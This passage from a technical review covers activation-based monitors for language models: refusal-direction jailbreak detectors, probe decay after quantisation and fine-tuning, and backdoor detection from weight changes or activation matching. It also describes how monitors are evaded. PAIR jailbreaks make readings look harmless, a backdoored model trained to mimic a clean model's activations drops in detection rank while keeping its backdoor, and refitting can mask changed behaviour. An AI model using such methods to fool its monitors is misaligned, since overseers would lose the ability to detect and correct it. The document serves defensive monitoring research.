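The effect is less impressive than the plot suggests because the comparison uses relative changes, and any improvement counts as infinite where the classifier alone catches nothing. In the smaller Gemma classifier, Mahalanobis distance raised recall by only 1.8 points for insecure code, compared with 3.9 points for sycophancy. Both this distance and the classifier's threshold also depend on more components than a plot can show. A failure can look far from normal in the plot without crossing a strict threshold.

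Feng and colleagues add that a model can lose distinctions that its training did not require. If a classifier never had to distinguish secure code from insecure code, its activations for the two may be nearly the same. No score could then detect a shift, inside the basis or outside it, and a better detector would have to use another model's activations.

### Distance between refusal readings

A monitor can take several readings along a known direction and check whether their combination is normal, instead of running two detectors side by side. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) proposes a jailbreak detector of this kind, Representation Trajectory Verification. It computes a separate refusal direction at each of layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama 3 8B. At each layer, it takes the cosine similarity between that layer's refusal direction and the activation for each of the prompt's last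 five tokens, which gives 15 numbers in total.

Derya and Sunar fit a mean and a covariance to these refusal readings for 100 harmless prompts, and separately for 100 harmful ones, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The score of a new prompt is its Mahalanobis distance from the nearer group. The detector flags prompts that match neither group, meaning those whose score exceeds the 95th percentile of the calibration scores. An ordinary harmful request passes because it resembles the harmful group, on the assumption that the model will refuse it without the detector.

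Using 15 readings avoids most of the loss in detection performance that comes from searching thousands of dimensions. By the formula above, a shift of 3 standard deviations gives an AUROC of about 0.82 in 15 dimensions, compared with 0.53 in all 4,096. The covariance of 15 readings is also much easier to estimate from 100 prompts.

Derya and Sunar tested the detector on nine existing types of jailbreak, with 50 prompts of each type and no jailbreaks in the calibration data. It caught every prompt of five types, and 96%, 88%, 72% and 58% of the other four. The lowest figure was for PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite a request in natural language until it succeeds. They explain that PAIR prompts produce readings close to those of harmless prompts. If a jailbreak makes all 15 readings look harmless, the detector cannot find it, even if the remainder of the activation is very unusual.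 Adding the length of that remainder as a second score might catch some of these prompts, but they did not try this.

This detector combines the two approaches only in part. It needs harmful prompts for both the refusal directions and one of its two reference groups, so it does not work from normal inputs alone. Derya and Sunar tested it on only one model, and a model with a different number of layers would need a new choice of layers.

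### Measurements that would establish the relation

These studies support parts of the geometry, but Lu and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues, who came closest to measuring the overlap, do not report the share of a behaviour direction inside a normal-input basis. The measurement itself is cheap, since it needs only the direction, the basis and one multiplication. Interpreting it would require several further measurements on the same model, layer and token position:

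- **The share for different basis sizes.** Researchers should compare it with k/d and with the share of differences between random groups of normal inputs.
- **The normal variance along the direction.** They should report this separately for the parts inside and outside the basis, because a small part of the direction can contribute most of the noise.
- **The path of real behavioural shifts.** A jailbreak or a change of persona may move activations mostly in other directions. Researchers should measure how much of each shift lies along the behaviour direction, how much lies elsewhere inside the basis, and how much lies outside both.
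- **Detection by every score on the same inputs.** This should include the projection of the remainder onto r, with thresholds set on normal inputs that nobody used for fitting.
- **False alarms on harmless controls.** Some controls should copy the form of the abnormal inputs, as in PatchBench, and others should come from unfamiliar subjects.

The first measurement can come out too high when researchers use too few prompts. A difference in means estimated from a limited number of prompts contains random variation, most of which lies inside the basis. In the invented model with 4,096 dimensions, the true shift has a squared length of 100. With 128 prompts on each side, and both sides varying as much as normal inputs, the random part would have an average squared length of 219. The measured share would then be about 0.55 instead of the true 0.2. With 10,000 prompts on each side, it would be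 about 0.21. Real refusal directions may be much longer relative to the noise, but researchers could check by computing the direction from each half of the data and comparing the results.

A causal experiment could test whether the parts of the direction r inside and outside the basis have the same effect. Researchers would scale both parts to the same length and steer the model with each. If only the part inside changed how often the model refuses, a monitor based on the part outside might detect harmful prompts by their style but miss changes in refusal. If the part outside also controlled refusal, researchers would have much better reason to expect a detector fitted on normal inputs to detect a change in the behaviour itself.

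## When the model, the persona or the language changes

Researchers derive a behaviour direction or a normal-input basis from one version of a model, usually as it answers English prompts in its default assistant persona. But developers keep training their models, and users write in other languages and ask the model to play other characters. Any of these changes can move activations without changing behaviour, or change behaviour in a way that the original direction or basis does not detect.

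### Comparing two versions of a model

A developer can compare two versions in four steps:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and new models, and record activations at the same layer and token positions.
2. Average the activations for each model and subtract: δ = new mean − old mean.
3. Project δ onto a behaviour direction from the old model, which gives the average change in the projection score.
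4. Subtract from δ the part that the old model's normal-input basis can reproduce. What is left is the part of the average change that the basis does not cover.

If each model writes its own answers, δ also includes the effect of their different wording. Giving both models the same written answers avoids this. An average can also hide a rare change, because a shift of 10 on one prompt in 100 moves the mean by only 0.1. The developer should therefore look at the differences for individual prompts too.

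The first two steps can reveal a lot about a model's fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied them to 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. The prompts were 10,000 samples of ordinary training text unrelated to those purposes, and the differences were taken from the first five tokens at the middle layer. Adding a multiple of δ to a fine-tuned model's activations made it produce text similar to its fine-tuning data. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats through fine-tuning on sequences of numbers. When it was steered with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee". A GPT-5 agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

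These traces may be unusually clear because the training data were so uniform. The researchers suspect overfitting, and mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. A small δ therefore does not show that training left behaviour unchanged.

### Changed behaviour or a changed representation

In the toy example from the first section, ordinary inputs have a mean of (4, 4), refused requests have a mean of (8, 1), and the threshold along the refusal direction is 3.3. Suppose that further training adds (1, −1) to every activation, but later layers adjust so that the model still refuses exactly the same requests. The ordinary input at (5, 3) moves to (6, 2), where both the projection score and the remainder flag it. The refusal mean also moves, and a new threshold of 4.7 would work as well as the old one did.

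Conversely, a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which trains models to lower a probe's score, warns of this risk and therefore also tests probes that keep learning after each model update and probes retrained from scratch.

Several controls help to separate the two explanations:

- **Score the answers.** If the reading changed but the answers did not, the representation probably moved.
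- **Repeat the original contrast.** The developer runs the old positive and negative examples through the new model. If a new probe separates them but the old one does not, the information has moved. If neither does, the model may have lost the distinction.
- **Steer the new model with the old direction.** If this no longer changes the behaviour, the old projection score is harder to trust.
- **Compare with a harmless update.** Training another copy on good answers from the same field, as Vetter and colleagues did, shows how far activations move because of the subject alone.

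Repeating the contrast is harder for persona vectors because the two versions of a model may not respond to the same instructions. Models trained only to continue text, for example, do not reliably follow system prompts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) instead describes a character called Alex and asks the model to continue a passage beginning "If Alex...". A vector from this format may differ from a chat model's vector partly because the prompts differ.

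### Old probes on updated models

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures how often routine updates make a probe unreliable. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze them, and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Some updates quantised the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

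| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The labels in this study describe properties of the prompts, such as whether a request is harmful, so training the model cannot change the correct labels. Lower AUROCs must therefore come from changes in the representation. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost AUROC, which suggests that the models still encoded the information, but differently.

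Probes for private information were the most fragile. Across all updates, 57% of them lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those that Duan calls refusal-compliance probes. The 8% figure is weak evidence that refusal readings are stable, because those probes separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, rather than refusals from answers. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used the same collection of prompts, XSTest, and found that standard probes on Qwen2.5 3B lost about 8 to 10 AUROC points after fine-tuning on refusals, but found no comparable loss from quantisation alone.

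A developer can often repair an old probe without new labels. The method runs the same prompts through both models and fits an affine map, a matrix A and a vector b, that converts new activations into old ones:

old activation ≈ A × new activation + b

The old probe then reads the converted activations. In one of Duan's tests, realignment without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and an affine map restored it in all nine cases tested. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so training had also stretched or skewed the representation.

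### Predicting the effects of training

How far a model moves along a persona vector during training might predict how its behaviour will change. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that changes in traits after fine-tuning correlated strongly with shifts along the matching persona vectors. They also used the vectors to flag training data likely to cause unwanted changes. Later evidence is more mixed. In OpenAI's study, the toxic persona feature rose before the misalignment score did, which could provide an early warning but makes the amount of bad behaviour hard to predict from the feature. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their map of natural and steerable traits still holds after fine-tuning.

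Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predict the spread of a trait without reading activations. They fine-tuned five models on answers that showed a trait in one field, such as unsafe medical advice, then measured how often the trait appeared there and in other fields. They converted each rate into a z value, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it, and fitted a line:

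z in the other field = α + β × z in the training field

With α = −1 and β = 1, for example, a model that gives unsafe answers 50% of the time in the training field would give them 16% of the time in the other field. A rate of 84% in the training field would correspond to 50% in the other.

For medical and do-it-yourself advice, one line fitted all five models and many training settings with an R² of 0.97. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. The line depends on which layers the training changes. For this pair of fields, β was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

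They also steered one model with the difference between its activations for unsafe and safe medical answers. Steering produced the most unsafe answers at middle layers. Training at deeper layers had caused less spread to other fields, but steering showed no such decline with depth. The layer where a direction steers best is therefore a poor guide to how training there will generalise.

This study shows that a developer can already make a fair prediction about a second field from a model's answers in the first. A persona reading needs to improve on that baseline. A good test would be whether it could identify an outlier before anyone tested the model in the second field. For example, when the training field was extreme sports and the other field was medicine, β was 0.16 for OLMo 3 7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

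### Directions from weight changes

A developer who has the weights of both versions can take directions from the weights instead of from examples of a behaviour. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the old weights from the new ones for the two matrices in each layer that write the outputs of attention and the MLP to the residual stream. They then use singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, to find the output directions that the weight change affects most. They keep 20 directions per matrix, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers.

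For each direction, the monitor stores the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation in normal traffic. It flags an input if any token's similarity falls outside this range, then widens the range to include it. The method caught 93% to 100% of backdoor uses in eight of nine sets of models, with false-positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it caught 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan think it caught fewer there because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal traffic.

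On five models whose training included poisoned feedback, this method caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A score based only on the size of the activation difference between versions caught between 12% and 97%. That score combines all the differences, whereas the weight change indicates which ones matter. The method was less consistent on models trained to forget a subject, flagging 36% to 95% of answers about that subject.

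The monitor's false-positive rate falls as it processes more normal inputs. For t directions and n inputs, the rate is at most about 2t/n, so 1,280 directions would need about 256,000 inputs to guarantee a rate of 1%. The measured rates can be much lower than this bound. However, because the range widens after the first alarm, another input with the same similarities will not raise a second one.

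### Matching a clean model to a suspect one

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* needs a clean public model rather than the suspect model's exact predecessor. It trains the clean model to match the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts, without labels. It then scores 518 groups of ten prompts, covering many subjects, and ranks the groups by how much the two models differ.

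One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. None of the 518 groups contained this exact trigger, but a group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a group expressing obsession with some fictional franchise scored 2.7. An auditor could therefore get close to the trigger without knowing it in advance. This would not work for a trigger such as a random string of characters, which has no related subjects. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the test somewhat favourable.

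They also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to evade detection by keeping its activations close to those of the clean model. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st place, but the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers. The researchers conclude that evading detection sacrifices the behaviour, but a backdoor that works on about half of its triggers could still do serious harm.

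### A test on outputs alone

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, need no access to weights or activations. Their test gives the same prompts to both models and uses a separate program to score each answer from 0 to 1, for toxicity or another behaviour. It measures the evidence for a change as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on how the two models' scores differ. After each prompt, the wealth is multiplied by:

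(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network trained on earlier scores to make profitable bets, and ε is the amount of change the developer will tolerate. The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. If behaviour has changed by no more than ε, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. If a change makes the wealth grow by 5% per prompt, the test reports it after 62 prompts.

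The developer can stop the test at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%, which isn't true of an ordinary significance test repeated after every prompt. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B to different degrees. Within 2,000 prompts, the test detected nearly 80% of the changes even for the versions closest to the original. They caution that the test is not designed to detect backdoors, because ordinary prompts may never contain the trigger.

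The three methods suit different situations:

| Method | What it needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from weight changes | Both sets of weights and normal traffic | Inputs that use behaviour added by training |
| Activation matching | The suspect's activations, a clean model and harmless text | Subjects on which the suspect behaves unusually |
| Sequential output test | Answers from both versions and a way to score them | A general change in a named behaviour |

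The output test can also serve as one of the controls described earlier. A developer could run it on the scored answers and again on the projection scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If only the projection scores have changed, the representation has probably moved.

### The same trait under another persona

A direction can become less accurate without any further training. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 paper, re-extracts trait vectors while the model is prompted to play other characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the character, and the differences follow a consistent pattern across traits and personas. They also correspond to differences in how steering changes behaviour and how well probes work. According to the paper, monitors may therefore get worse as the model moves away from its default assistant persona, which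 is when a developer may need them most.

A moderate change in a vector can substantially reduce recall at a strict threshold. Suppose activations vary equally in all directions, a trait shifts them by 3 standard deviations along the new vector, and the old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The shift along the old vector is only 2.4 standard deviations. AUROC falls slightly, from 0.98 to 0.96, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 75% to 53%.

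A new character may also shift the average score without rotating the vector, in which case a new threshold is enough. A monitor could use the Assistant Axis to decide when its other readings are reliable. If the model is far from its default persona, the monitor could switch to a reference calibrated on role-play or pass the conversation to a text classifier.

### Refusal and the assistant persona across languages

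Two studies seem to disagree about whether directions from English work in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages. Removing the English refusal direction made models comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai also worked in the other languages, typically raising compliance to around 90% or more.

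Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.74. Two independent axes for the same language had a similarity of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference. They also tested the English threshold for activation capping, which raises lower projection scores to that threshold. The average default response was above the threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so capping would alter the model's ordinary state in those languages.

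Both results can hold because steering and thresholds test different things. Ablation removes whatever lies along a direction, so it can work whatever the baseline activation is, whereas a threshold works only if that baseline stays the same. In the invented shop example from an earlier section, English replies have a mean score of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, and the alarm goes off below 6.8. If Swahili replies have a mean of 7 with the same spread, 46% of ordinary ones will raise an alarm. If role-play in Swahili also scores 5 points lower than in English, the axis still separates role-play from ordinary replies just as well, and only the threshold is wrong.

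The Assistant Axis also changes direction between languages, but steering with the English axis can still work in other languages. With a cosine similarity of 0.74, about three quarters of a push along the English axis also acts along the other language's axis. When Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen away from the assistant persona during a role-play jailbreak, steering along each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis.

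The choice of languages explains some of the contrast too. Yoo and colleagues class 11 of the refusal study's 13 non-English languages as having many or moderate online resources. In their own study, the persona axes for these two groups were closer to the English axis, with average similarities of 0.85 and 0.78, compared with 0.58 for languages with few resources. The studies also concern different behaviours and mostly different models, so refusal may be more uniform across languages than the assistant persona.

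All 30 languages fall below the English threshold, but Lu and colleagues report that this threshold is close to the mean score of default English responses, so a slightly lower mean is enough to fall below it. Languages with fewer pages on the web tended to have default scores further towards role-play, with a rank correlation of 0.83, which is stronger evidence than the threshold result. Yoo and colleagues used machine translations that no native speaker had checked, which may have affected some languages more than others.

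The refusal study also found that harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in other languages than in English, even though the directions between the two groups were nearly parallel across languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the silhouette score, a measure of this separation, was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. Wang and colleagues think poor separation explains why translated jailbreaks succeed, but the score does not track their success closely. Yoruba scored higher than German, at 0.32, yet Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. A monitor's recall and false-positive rate therefore need to be measured in each language it covers.

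### Refitting a normal-input basis

A normal-input basis has more parts that can go out of date than a single direction does. Fine-tuning may make its mean, components, variances and threshold all inaccurate, so the developer may need to refit them. For a new language or persona, a separate mean and threshold may be enough if activations still vary along the same directions.

Quantisation may also matter more for a basis than for the probes that Duan tested. Rounding adds small errors in many directions, and Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to directions with little normal variation. If the standard deviation along one such direction is 0.5 and rounding adds independent errors that also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average squared deviation doubles. The developer should at least check the false-positive rate before keeping the old threshold.

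Refitting can hide the change that the monitor should detect. In the toy example, every activation moved by (1, −1). A basis refitted on the new activations would have a mean of (5, 3), and all four ordinary inputs would have the same remainders as before training. These remainders are correct if only the representation moved. But if the same shift made the model refuse more harmless requests, the refitted monitor would treat the new refusals as normal.

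Realignment with an affine map carries the same risk. If behaviour has changed on some of the paired prompts, the map learns to convert the new behaviour's activations into the old ones. With 4,096 entries per activation, an unrestricted map can usually match 4,097 pairs exactly, however training has changed them. Activation matching fails for the same reason if the harmless text it uses already triggers the hidden behaviour.

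A developer can reduce the risk by refitting in this order:

1. Run the old calibration prompts through the new model, score them against the old reference, and save the results.
2. Compare the two models' answers to those prompts, by reading a sample or with an output test.
3. Investigate any changed answers, and fit the new basis only on prompts for which the new model's behaviour is acceptable.
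4. Set the threshold on normal inputs that the fit did not use, then test the monitor on saved examples of abnormal behaviour.
5. Keep the original prompts, answers and reference for comparison with later versions.

The last step matters most when changes are gradual. Suppose each weekly update moves the average activation by 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction, and the developer refits the basis every week. Each weekly comparison will show a shift of only 0.3 standard deviations, but after ten weeks the average will have moved by 3. Running the original prompts through the latest version and comparing the activations with the first reference would reveal the full change.
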